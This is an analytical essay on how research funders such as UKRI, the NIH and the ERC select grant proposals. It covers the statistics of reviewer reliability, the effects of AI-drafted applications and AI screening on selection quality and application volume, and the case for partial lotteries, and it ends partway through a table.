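# AI-Written Grant Applications, AI-Assisted Review and the Case for Funding Lotteries

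## How research funders choose between proposals

Research funders are the public agencies and charities that pay for scientific and scholarly projects. Most give out much of their money by competition. Researchers submit written proposals, other experts read and score them, and the funder pays for the projects with the best scores until the money runs out. Researchers now use generative AI, software that produces text on request, to draft proposals, and some funders have begun to use it to screen them.

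UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is a useful example because it publishes its procedures in detail and is now changing them in response to AI. It consists of seven research councils, each covering a group of disciplines, plus Research England, which funds universities by formula, and Innovate UK, which funds businesses. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports in *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) that UKRI had a budget of £9.6 billion in 2023-24 and that its average competitively awarded grant was about £500,000.

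### From announcement to submission

To open a funding call, UKRI officials choose an area that serves its strategy, a senior official approves a business case, and the agency publishes the call with its rules. Applicants choose the topic in some calls, while the funder or a government department sets it in others. UKRI also says in the call whether it will limit the number of applications (UKRI, *Demand management for funding applications*). A recent call for doctoral training awards, for example, allowed each research organisation to lead only one bid (Salmon, 2026, *the challenges of grant assessment reform*).

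The researcher then writes a proposal that makes the case for the project. UKRI's *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service* sets out five core sections. Under "Vision", applicants explain what they hope to achieve and why it matters. Under "Approach", they explain how they will do it and what could go wrong. In a section on the team, they explain why these people can do the work, which UKRI wants as a narrative rather than a conventional CV. They must also justify the larger costs, such as staff or any piece of equipment above £25,000, and discuss ethical problems, including possible misuse of the results.

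An application is almost entirely prose written by the applicant. UKRI tells applicants to make the proposal self-contained and to use links only for references, and it tells reviewers to judge only what the application contains. The people who decide therefore know the project mainly through an account by someone who wants it funded. This has always rewarded good writers, which is why an easy source of good writing matters so much to funders.

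After an applicant submits a proposal, staff check that the person, the organisation and the project are eligible. Traditionally this check involves no scientific judgement. UKRI plans to test letting its own staff reject weak applications before any outside expert sees them. The test is one of eight measures it announced in September 2026.

### Reviews, panel and funding line

Proposals that pass go to outside experts. Funders worldwide usually use two or three reviewers per proposal, according to an independent report that UKRI published. Each UKRI reviewer normally has 21 days to comment on the proposal under the assessment criteria and give it an overall score from 1 (poor) to 6 (exceptional).

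A reviewer's score is an estimate of merit, the real worth of a proposed project, which nobody observes directly. The project does not yet exist when the reviewer reads the proposal, and it may never exist if the funder turns it down, so there is often no later result to check the score against. Reviewers also have to interpret the scale. A proposal with "very minor weaknesses" fits the definition of a 5 and one with "minor weaknesses" fits the definition of a 4, so the reviewer has to decide which description applies. According to UKRI's *How we make decisions*, reviewers at this stage do not usually compare the proposal with its rivals either. As a result, two reviewers often give the same proposal different scores.

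UKRI sends the anonymous reviews to the applicant, who may reply. A panel of experts then considers the proposals in a funding call together and agrees a final score for each. According to UKRI's general description, panel members base their scores on the application, the reviews and the reply. The Arts and Humanities Research Council gives its panels less freedom. Where outside reviews exist, UKRI's *How AHRC panels work* tells panels to judge only from the reviews and the reply, and not to reassess the application. In calls without outside reviewers, panel members do all the scoring themselves, usually before they meet.

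Panels may also use a different scale from the reviewers. Medical Research Council panels score from 1 to 10. UKRI's *Peer review panel scoring and definitions* describes a 6 as having "clear" weaknesses, a 7 as having "minor" ones, and a 10 as a proposal the panel would find hard to improve.

Reviewing traditionally produces a ranked list of proposals. UKRI funds them from the top down until the budget runs out, at a point called the funding line. The share of applications above that line is the success rate. UKRI (2025) reported that it assessed 30,550 applications in 2024-25 and made 5,667 awards, a success rate of 19%. The rate had been 36% in 2017-18, and it fell because applications doubled while awards hardly grew. At a 19% success rate, a call with 100 proposals funds the nineteenth but not the twentieth, even if the panel could barely tell them apart.

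The National Audit Office concluded that UKRI's budget is far too small for all the high-quality proposals it receives, so a low success rate does not mean that most proposals are bad. Quality thresholds can also limit how many proposals are funded. CRANE, a UKRI-supported network for cybersecurity research, offered up to about £580,000 in one call but warned in *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems* that some of it might stay unspent if too few applications met the quality threshold.

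UKRI now prefers to sort proposals into three tiers, and ranks them in full only where tiers are impractical. The top tier has priority for funding, the bottom tier is rejected, and the middle tier competes for the remaining money. One of UKRI's options for the middle tier is random allocation, a partial lottery that draws only from proposals experts have judged good enough. Supporters argue that little is lost by drawing lots when scores cannot distinguish between the proposals.

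The panel's list is formally advice. UKRI staff review it and a senior official authorises the awards. In practice the official has little room to follow a personal preference instead, because under the Haldane principle, which is part of UK law, decisions on individual research projects are best taken after evaluating the quality and likely impact of the research. UKRI relies on independent experts for that evaluation.

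At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, panel members write the reviews themselves, and the scale is reversed, with 1 as the best score. *Scoring & Summary Statements*, an older guide for NIH applicants, explains that the overall score need not follow from the scores on separate criteria, so an important project that is not innovative can still be rated exceptional. The NIH also publishes a funding rate that counts investigators, whereas UKRI's rate counts applications, so the two are not directly comparable. The NIH rate has fallen too. *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a news item from the American nursing leaders' association AONL, reports a drop from 27% to 20% in one year for established investigators. More people applied, and there was less money for new awards because the administration required the NIH to pay for multiyear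 grants in full at the start.

The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of investigator-led research, judges proposals on scientific excellence alone, while UKRI also considers impact where a call asks for it. Like many funders, the ERC restricts when unsuccessful applicants may reapply, but Salmon reports that its rule caused enormous controversy in 2026.

### What counts as a good selection

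Selection quality measures how well this process works, so changes in it can show whether AI makes the process better or worse. It compares the average merit of the funded projects with what a perfect choice and a random choice would give. Suppose a funder receives ten proposals, with merits of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and can fund two. A perfect panel funds the 9 and the 10, for an average of 9.5. Picking two at random gives 5.5 on average. A panel that funds the 10 and the 6 averages 8, which is 2.5 points better than chance out of a possible 4.

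The result depends heavily on how merit is spread across projects. The National Audit Office observes that transformative impact usually comes from a small group of highly successful outliers. Suppose the best of the ten projects is worth 100 and the others keep their earlier values. Random choice now averages 14.5. A panel that funds the second- and third-best projects averages only 8.5, which is worse than chance, even though its choices look reasonable. In such a field, recognising the rare exceptional project matters more than ranking the solid ones correctly, so a process that makes proposals look alike could greatly reduce the value of the funded research even if most of the rankings stayed sensible.

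Nobody can do this arithmetic for a real call for proposals because the merits are unknown. Researchers have to judge selection quality indirectly, for instance by checking whether reviewers agree with one another or whether highly scored projects later produce more. Both measures can mislead, since reviewers may agree because they share a prejudice, and a project may do well because it was funded.

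Funders want to choose good proposals, but they also want to limit the time the process takes. Researchers spend time writing proposals, reviewers spend time reading them, and everybody waits for a decision. UKRI wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031, and Salmon quotes the British science minister, Chris McDonald, calling funding competitions a "value-destroying activity". A somewhat worse selection might be worth accepting if it freed enough working time for research.

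Funders also care about fairness, and UKRI is legally required to consider equality. UKRI found that in 2023-24, 27% of lead applicants with a disclosed disability won funding, compared with 32% of those without one. The gap does not by itself show that assessors were biased, but funders have to explain gaps like this.

Favoring the most feasible proposals can reduce the variety of research. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes two hypothetical researchers who study AI-driven news systems. One works on a language with few speakers and has no dataset, while the other works on English and already has data and preliminary results. A panel can reasonably call the English project more feasible. If panels do so every time, the small language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before, although no single decision was wrong. The paper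 also cites a 2018 study of Dutch grants by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, which compared early-career applicants just above and just below a funding line. The two groups had nearly identical review scores, but the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding over the next eight years. The study did not find that work done with the first grant explained the difference. If this is typical, an applicant's track record partly reflects earlier luck.

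These aims conflict. Larger and longer grants, another of UKRI's eight measures, reduce the number of competitions, but each decision then matters more and fewer ideas get funded. Boldness is also hard to achieve. UKRI's policy is to take high risks for high rewards when it awards grants, but when the National Audit Office surveyed 22 staff, 17 described the practice as cautious or even more risk-averse. The sample is small, but everyone in it had influence over funding decisions.

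### Where AI enters

AI first affects selection at the writing stage. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lets applicants use generative AI, but not to produce a whole application or section without human involvement. Reviewers may not speculate about whether an applicant used it, so they must assess the text as written, even though it may now be more polished than the applicant could have made it alone. The old NIH guide warned applicants that presentation "can make or break" their chances. If everyone can get good presentation for almost nothing, it no longer helps reviewers tell applicants apart. Trattner and LaRosa expect panels to respond by relying more on preliminary data, established collaborations and past delivery, all of which partly reflect who received funding before.

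Reviewers have the same AI tools as applicants. UKRI lets them use AI to polish the language of a review, but forbids them to use it to evaluate the proposal or to enter any part of the proposal into an AI tool. This rule is difficult to enforce because reviewers work alone and UKRI's guidance lets them write their reviews elsewhere and paste them into its system.

The most contested use of AI is screening by the funder itself. It emerged in September 2026 that the CRANE network had used an AI tool to reject half of the proposals in a call before a human had read them (Times Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). Academics protested, and within two weeks the network promised to reassess every application (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, 2026). UKRI is moving more carefully and will first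 run AI on past applications to compare the results with the decisions people made. This trial can measure whether AI agrees with panels, but it is harder to tell whether either recognises merit. In early evidence on agreement, Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested small open models on 2,267 UKRI proposals and found that the best of them agreed with individual reviewers slightly less than the reviewers agreed with each other.

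A ranked list of proposals is useful only if better projects tend to produce better proposals and reviewers' mistakes differ enough to cancel out when a panel combines their views. AI drafting threatens the link between the quality of a project and the quality of its proposal. AI screening can also make mistakes less independent, because two runs of one model, or two models with similar training, may misjudge the same proposal in the same way. If proposals no longer reflect the quality of projects and similar models screen them, the ranking may not show which projects are better.

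## How much a review score says about a proposal's merit

Reviewers disagreed about proposals long before anyone used AI to write them. How much harm AI can do depends partly on how well human scores identified good projects before then. The evidence on this is indirect and comes from agreement between reviewers and the later results of funded projects.

### Reliability, and why funders average several reviews

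Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, describe the simplest model of a review score. Each score is the merit of the proposal, which is the same for every reviewer, plus an error, which differs from reviewer to reviewer and averages out to zero. Inter-reviewer reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from merit. If M is the variance (a standard measure of spread) of merit across proposals and E is the variance of the errors, the reliability of a single review is

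r = M / (M + E)

The value of r is 0 when scores are all error and 1 when reviewers always agree. In this model, r also equals the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposals, so researchers can estimate it from the scores alone.

Averaging several reviews helps because the errors partly cancel while the merit stays. With k independent reviews the error variance falls from E to E/k, and the reliability of the average becomes

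R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliability increases when a funder averages several reviews. If a single review has a reliability of 0.24, the average of three has a reliability of 0.49. Each further review adds less than the one before: five give 0.61 and ten give 0.76. Researchers often treat 0.75 as the threshold for "good" reliability. Reaching it would take ten reviews of every proposal, but most funders get two or three.

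The formula assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If every reviewer overrates applicants from famous universities, averaging ten reviews does not reduce that bias.

### How far reviewers agree

*Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), by Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon, reports the best-known early experiment. They sent new reviewers 150 proposals on which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had recently decided, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. Half had won funding. Each proposal averaged three or four reviews from each set of reviewers, and the two sets of average scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.66. Cole and colleagues reported that the new reviews "reversed" the funding decision in 25% of cases, and concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on its qualities and half on luck.

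Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected to the word "reversed" because nobody had made a second funding decision. Cole and colleagues had ranked the 50 proposals in each field by their new scores and counted those that moved between the top and bottom halves. The NSF had actually funded 36% to 41% of new proposals in these fields in 1975, and its officials read the reviewers' comments as well as their scores. Harnad also argued that the count of reversals adds no information beyond the correlations. The arithmetic supports this. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), two rankings that correlate at 0.62 place about 29% of proposals in opposite halves, close to the reported 25%. Random rankings would place 50% there, so the reported result is about halfway between perfect agreement and chance. It implies a reliability of about 0.3 for a single review.

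Nicholas Graves, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke (2011) studied how often luck decides individual applications to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. They randomly redrew the panel members' scores many times to simulate panels with different members. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reports that 59% of the 620 funded applications lost their grants in at least some redraws, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications won in every one. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, cite the 59% as evidence for awarding grants by lottery. However, that figure includes grants that rarely lost as well as those that lost half the time, so it measures how many decisions were uncertain, not how many were wrong. An earlier Canadian study by Nancy Mayo and colleagues, which Wang also describes, found that even the top-ranked proposal in a competition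 would have missed the cut-off 9% to 35% of the time, depending on which two reviewers scored it.

Larger datasets give similar reliabilities for single reviews. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel's *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (2012) reports a reliability of 0.26 across 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. Jerrim and de Vries (2023) found a correlation of about 0.2 between reviewers across about 4,000 proposals to the UK's Economic and Social Research Council. Human reviewers correlated at 0.24 in the UKRI data that Thelwall, Yusuf and colleagues used to test AI scoring.

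The most detailed recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. The researchers registered their analysis plan before running the statistics. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. Applications received three to five reviews on average, which raised the reliability of the average score to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviews per application to reach 0.75.

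Hesselberg and colleagues also found that stable differences in how strictly reviewers score explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Adjusting every reviewer's scores to a common standard would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the variation arose from how a particular reviewer responded to a particular proposal. Subject specialists disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they notice more of the questions on which informed people differ. If so, some of what counts as error in the model is useful information about a proposal that one expert has and another lacks.

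*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) measures reviewer agreement outside grant funding. It covers over 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews since 2011 for observing time on ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile. When two reviewers had both assessed the same pair of proposals, they put them in the same order 56% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the normal model, this corresponds to a single-review reliability of about 0.2, similar to the grant studies. Since 2021, ALMA has asked each reviewer to rank ten proposals and has collected ten reviews of each proposal. About 26% of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank, compared with about 41% if the rankings were random.

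Panel discussion brings reviewers closer together. At ALMA, panel members agreed on how to rank a pair of proposals 63% to 71% of the time after a meeting. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that this need not make the scores more accurate, because members may defer to a senior colleague or to whoever spoke first. The better test is whether two separate panels agree. A Finnish study by Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), which Wang cites, gave the same 65 proposals to two panels. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores had. Wang also cites a 2017 study of mock NIH panels by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, in which discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them.

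### The objection that strong proposals always look alike

In a 2018 study, Pier and colleagues asked reviewers to score 25 proposals in a simulation of the NIH review process and estimated the reliability of their scores at zero. Other writers have since cited the study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

All 25 proposals, however, had already won NIH funding. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) argue in *When zero may not be zero* that this choice of sample could by itself produce a very low figure. Reliability depends on how much merit varies compared with reviewers' errors. Suppose merit has a variance of 1 across all applications and the errors have a variance of 2, so that r is 0.33. If a study includes only strong proposals, whose merit has a variance of 0.2, r falls to 0.09, even though the reviewers are just as accurate. Erosheva and colleagues tested this on 2,076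 NIH applications and 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS). Across the full range of applications, the reliability of the averaged scores was above 0.6 in both datasets. When they kept only the top proposals, estimates of zero became quite likely. Having few reviews per proposal also produced zeros by chance.

In the Norwegian data, reviewers at the Foundation Dam differed from each other by fewer points than reviewers at any other funder in the study, yet the foundation had the lowest reliability, 0.18. Its scores were so close together that even small disagreements between reviewers were large relative to the differences between proposals.

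If the objection explained most of the low agreement in the field, studies of all applications would find high reliability. Most of the figures in this comparison come from Erosheva and colleagues' survey of earlier work.

| Funder | Proposals | Range compared | Reliability of one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 150 | Full | 0.18–0.37 |
| AIBS | 260 | Full | 0.14–0.41 |
| Austrian Science Fund (Mutz and colleagues) | 8,329 | Full | 0.26 |
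| Four Norwegian funders (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 24,690 | All with at least two comparable reviews | 0.18–0.29 |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | Top 78% | 0.15–0.17 |
| NIH (Pier and colleagues) | 25 | About the top 18% | 0.00–0.08 |

The restricted samples do have the lowest reliability, so the objection is correct about Pier's study. But even in studies that include all proposals, a single review has a reliability of only about 0.2 to 0.35 in most cases.

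Restriction may not fully explain Pier's estimate of zero either. Suppose that r is 0.33 across all applications and that the NIH chose the top 18% using average scores with a reliability of 0.6. Because those scores were imperfect, the chosen proposals would still vary a fair amount in merit, and r among them would be about 0.21. That is above the 95% confidence interval in Pier's study, which runs from 0 to 0.14. The NIH had funded some of the proposals only after revision, which may have made them more alike, and 25 proposals is a small sample. Reviewers may also find excellent proposals harder to tell apart than this model predicts.

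The difficulty of comparing strong proposals matters to funders because, when success rates are low, most close decisions concern strong proposals. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) reports how often pairs of reviewers scored an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding threshold. They did so for 81% to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. The reviewers' scores differed by more points on the weaker applications, but those differences rarely mattered, because an application that one reviewer calls fair and another calls deficient will not win funding either way.

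### From reliability to the quality of funded projects

A funder wants to know how good its chosen projects are, but reliability measures how closely reviewers agree. Bartoš and Martinková's model connects the two if merit and errors both follow a normal distribution and the part of the scores that reviewers share is merit. Merit is conveniently measured in standard deviations from the average application, so 0 is average and only about one application in six is above 1.

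A funder might collect three reviews of each proposal, each review with the UKRI reliability of 0.24, and fund the 10% of proposals with the highest average scores.

1. The reliability of the average score is 0.49, from the Spearman-Brown formula.
2. That is the share of the variation in average scores that comes from merit. The correlation between average score and merit is its square root, 0.70.
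3. A proposal that scores one standard deviation above the mean therefore has an expected merit of 0.70 standard deviations above the mean. Part of its high score is probably luck.
4. The top 10% of a normal distribution lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the funded proposals have average scores that far above the mean.
5. Their average merit is 0.70 × 1.755, or 1.22.

A perfect panel would achieve 1.755 and a random choice 0. By this measure, three rather unreliable reviews capture about 70% of the possible gain. That percentage does not depend on the success rate. At UKRI's 19%, a perfect choice would average 1.43 and the three reviews would average 1.00.

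| Reviews per proposal | Reliability of the average | Average merit of the funded 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.53 |

A single review achieves about half of what a perfect panel would. Going from three reviews to ten adds 0.31 but more than triples the work, which helps explain why funders accept reliabilities well below 0.75.

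Luck still plays a large part in individual cases. In the same example, slightly under half of the proposals that truly belong in the top 10% win funding. If the funder repeated the competition with three new reviewers for each proposal, only about a third of the winners would win again, but the new winners would also have an average merit of 1.22. Many proposals just below the line are about as good as those just above it, so different reviewers choose different winners of similar quality. Only about 5% of the funded projects would be worse than the average application. The Australian finding that most funded grants could have lost is therefore consistent with a process that works fairly well overall.

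Scores are least useful at the funding line. If two proposals' average scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the higher-scoring one has about a 53% chance of being the better project. A funder that chose between these two at random would lose almost nothing, but it would lose a lot by choosing at random from all applications.

### Whether better scores lead to better results

All of this depends on reviewers agreeing because they recognise merit, not because they share a prejudice. Researchers have tested this by following projects after they received funding.

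The largest such study, by Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015; annotated by Science in the Classroom as *Does peer review choose the best science?*), examined 137,215 of the NIH's main research project grants, called R01s, funded between 1980 and 2008. It compared each grant's percentile score (lower is better) with the publications, citations and patents that followed. A score one standard deviation worse, about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications.

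These figures compare grants that the same panel assessed in the same year. Li and Agha also adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications, grants, degrees and institutions, because a panel could seem to judge proposals well just by favouring people who always publish a lot. Adjusting for earlier publications reduced the effect somewhat, and the other adjustments hardly changed it. Scores were best at predicting exceptional papers. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%. Scores did not help identify projects that would produce little-cited work.

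Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Because NIH institutes now seldom fund anything scored worse than the 20th percentile, the reanalysis kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. Within this group, the percentile score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. When they compared a grant from the more-cited half with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Of the grants with a perfect percentile score of zero, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and leave the choice among them to chance or to the agency's priorities.

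The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Fang and colleagues also found that each percentile point went with about 10 fewer citations, so a ten-point difference corresponds to nearly 100, a large gap when the average grant in Li and Agha's sample received 291. But citations varied so much between grants, with a standard deviation of 574, that a gap that is clear across thousands of grants is almost invisible between two of them. Li and Agha tested whether scores improve a whole portfolio of grants, while Fang and colleagues tested whether scores can distinguish one good application from another.

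Both studies are also limited, as Pier's was, by including only funded projects. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, illustrate the problem with a classic test for choosing trainee pilots. Test scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training, but the correlation for the same test fell to 0.18 among the 13% of candidates with the best scores. They add that the NIH often renegotiates a project after review, so the funded project may differ from the one the reviewers scored, and that scientists often cite papers because they support an argument, not because they are good. Lindner and Nakamura worked at the NIH centre that manages most of these reviews, so they had an interest in defending them, but their statistical point is sound.

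If NIH scores tracked merit as closely as the three reviews in the worked example, their correlation with merit would be 0.70 across all applications, but restricting the sample to the top 20% would lower it to about 0.41. In Fang and colleagues' data, the correlation between scores and citations works out to only about 0.09. The gap between 0.41 and 0.09 makes sense if citations are a very rough measure of merit, with a correlation of around 0.2. That is plausible in data that mix many fields and three decades, especially as Fang and colleagues could not adjust the citations for the year of the award. Alternatively, the scores may track merit less well than the example assumes. These data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

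Evidence about projects below the usual funding line is more useful, because it includes weaker scores. In 2009 the US government's economic stimulus gave the NIH money to fund applications it would normally have rejected. According to Matt Clancy's *What does peer review know?*, a 2015 study by Park, Lee and Kim found that normally funded projects produced 13% more publications than the stimulus-funded ones. The stimulus-funded projects' most cited papers also received 7% fewer citations. Wang describes a smaller study by Narasimhan Danthi and colleagues, which compared 165 stimulus-funded heart, lung and blood grants with 458 ordinary ones and found no clear difference in citations per dollar, although the stimulus grants were shorter and cheaper. Better-scored projects seem to have a real but modest advantage near the funding line.

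Wang avoids the missing outcomes by studying 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, many of which were later published elsewhere. Wang ranked the papers by average review score and compared the top-ranked ones with a random draw from the same pool. The top-ranked papers received more citations over the following two years, whether Wang selected a small or a large number of them. Average review scores therefore contained useful information even among rejected papers. However, Wang could trace citations for only about 70% of the papers, and judging a finished paper is easier than judging a plan.

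### How far to trust the estimate

Together, the studies suggest that review scores are noisy. They are much better than chance at separating strong applications from the rest, but poor at ranking the strong ones. The estimate that three reviews give an average merit of 1.22 does not depend much on the exact reliability (r). It would be 1.15 if r were 0.20 and 1.38 if r were 0.35.

It depends much more on treating everything reviewers share as merit. Bartoš and Martinková note that if ratings are not fully valid, the error rates in their model are only a lower limit. Likewise, 1.22 is too high if the shared part includes prejudice or fashion. The assumption that errors are independent matters for the same reason, since an error all three reviewers make counts as agreement. But some disagreement reflects different expertise, and then averaging captures more merit than the formula allows.

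The normal distribution is also a simplification, because it allows for hardly any of the outliers that can account for most of the value of funded research. Li and Agha's results on the most cited papers are encouraging on this point, although they cover only projects the NIH funded.

The model also assumes that reviewers respond to the project, but they read a proposal. Reviewers read the same text, so if a skilled writer makes an ordinary project sound exciting, they will all tend to overrate it, and the formula will count their shared mistake as merit. Li and Agha found that adjusting for applicants' previous grants, a rough indicator of experience in writing proposals, barely changed the link between scores and results. That suggests NIH panels' scores did not mostly reflect writing skill. However, the study's data end in 2008, when even a capable person needed a good deal of time to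 write a persuasive proposal.

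## What cheap writing does to the number of applications

Researchers decide whether to apply for a grant partly by how much work the application takes. If AI reduces that work, more people will apply, and some will apply more often.

### The decision to apply

A researcher who applies for a grant spends time now for a chance of money later. Applying pays when

p × V > c

Here p is the applicant's chance of winning, c is the number of working days it takes to write the proposal, and V is the value of the grant to the applicant, measured as the most working days they would give up to have it for certain. V is much smaller than the number of working days the grant's budget would buy, because the winner has to do the research in return.

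Suppose a grant is worth 200 working days to the applicant. If the proposal takes 30 days to write, applying is worthwhile only when the chance of winning is above 30/200, or 15%. If AI cuts the writing to 3 days, any chance above 1.5% is enough.

Whether it makes sense to apply depends on the applicant's own chance of success, which may differ from the success rate of the call. In a call that funds 15% of applications, a researcher with a strong record may have a 30% chance and another a 3% chance. The second researcher won't apply if the application takes 30 days to write, but applying makes sense if it takes 3 days.

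Each new application lowers everyone else's chance of success. Suppose a funder awards 100 such grants a year and all applicants have the same chance. If an application takes 30 days to write, researchers keep applying until the success rate falls to 15%, at about 667 applications. If writing time then drops to 3 days, an application with a 15% chance still has an expected value of 30 days of work, so more people apply until the success rate falls to 1.5%, at about 6,667 applications.

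Before the change, applicants wrote 667 proposals at 30 days each, or about 20,000 days in total. Afterwards they write 6,667 proposals at 3 days each, which is also about 20,000 days, so competition has cancelled the whole saving. Reviewing takes ten times as much work, because there are ten times as many proposals and each takes as long to assess as before.

This is an extreme case, since a field has only so many eligible researchers and ideas, and funders can cap applications. But milder cases have an effect in the same direction. A lower success rate also encourages each person to submit more, because three applications at a 5% success rate give about the same chance of a grant as one at 15%. Rejected applicants already have a draft they can adapt with little work for the next call or another funder.

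No applicant has a reason to submit fewer applications. A German essay on AI and research funding, *Wissenschaft im Antragsmodus* (Think Ordo!, 2026), compares reviewers' attention to the shared pasture in Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", where each farmer gains by overgrazing. Applicants consider the hours they spend writing, but not the hours reviewers spend reading or the small loss in everyone else's chances.

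### Whether more applications mean better projects

More applications don't necessarily make selection worse, because a funder with more to choose from can be pickier. The essay also points out that the effort of writing an application may have deterred excellent researchers as well as weak ones. Someone with a heavy teaching load, or someone who writes slowly in English, might have had a good project but not a spare month to write the application. The effect on selection quality depends on who the new applicants are and whether reviewing keeps pace.

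In the model of review scores, a funder might collect four reviews of each proposal, each with a reliability of 0.24, and fund 19% of applications. The average merit of its funded projects is then 1.07 standard deviations above that of the average application. If applications double and the number of grants stays the same, the success rate falls to 9.5%.

| Average merit of funded projects (1.07 before the increase) | Same total reviewing: two reviews each | Twice the reviewing: four reviews each |
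|---|---|---|
| Newcomers as good as earlier applicants | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| Newcomers half a standard deviation weaker on average | 0.91 | 1.14 |

If the funder can double the reviewing, it benefits even if the extra applications are weaker than the existing ones. If it cannot, extra applications of equal quality bring almost no benefit, and weaker ones lead it to fund worse projects than before. The funder's ability to find more reviewers therefore matters as much as the quality of the extra applications.

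According to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026), some European Research Council (ERC) panels must now assess more than 250 proposals, up from 50 to 150. The ERC has dropped its requirement that panels discuss every project in depth.

### How many applicants use AI, and how much time it saves

*Rebuilding the Assessment System* (Salter and Salandra, 2026) reports that four in five applicants to Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds businesses, now use generative AI to prepare their bids. This is the best figure on use, but Innovate UK's applicants are mostly companies, and "use" can mean anything from correcting a paragraph to drafting the whole bid. Salter and Salandra conclude that a plausible application now takes much less effort to produce, while assessing one takes as much as before.

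Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, estimated academic researchers' use of AI from the text of their grant proposals and summaries. They obtained confidential NSF and NIH proposals, including unsuccessful ones, from two large US research universities, as well as the public summaries of all funded grants. They had an AI model rewrite summaries from 2021, before such tools were common, and used the differences in word frequency between the originals and the rewrites to estimate what share of the sentences in later summaries a model had altered.

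The estimates were stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. Proposals from 2023 to 2025 fell into two groups, one in which AI had altered almost no sentences and one in which it had altered around 10% to 15%. The method probably misses much AI use because it depends on the style of one older model, covers only the summaries, and cannot detect applicants who used AI to plan a proposal and then wrote the text themselves. Its estimates are therefore compatible with the Innovate UK figure, but neither shows how many days applicants save.

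There is little direct evidence on how long it takes to write an application with AI. In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape*, the statistician Adrian Barnett describes testing an AI writing tool on an Australian research council scheme. Barnett gave the tool the scheme's criteria, some advice on good applications, a title and an aim. After about twenty more prompts and two hours of work, the application was nearly finished, and Barnett thought it could win funding with a little polishing. However, the title and aim came from one of Barnett's own failed applications, so the idea had already been developed, and no panel scored the result.

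Geraint Rees of University College London goes further in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*. AI agents, which can carry out a task in many steps without further instructions, could write and submit applications by themselves, and Rees argues that the cost of one more application then "falls to zero". That is true of writing the text, but applicants still have to agree plans with partners, budget the project, gather preliminary data and get their university's approval. For large projects these tasks may take longer than the writing, so the example's fall from 30 days to 3 is probably too steep for many schemes today.

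### What has happened to application numbers

The widest count is a survey of 12 funders in six countries by Rees and James Wilsdon, director of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders work. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* summarises the survey, which found that applications rose 17% between 2022 and 2024 and 57% between 2022 and 2025. That implies a rise of about 34% in 2025 alone. Growth since 2022 ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, which pay researchers to work in another country. All 12 funders are RoRI partners, so they may not be typical.

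Two European schemes publish enough detail to follow them year by year. The table lists the ERC's Starting Grants, which fund early-career researchers, by the year of the call. Each of these calls closes the previous autumn.

| Scheme and call | Applications | Grants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie 2023 | 8,039 | | 15.8% |
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie 2024 | 10,360 | | 16.4–16.6% |
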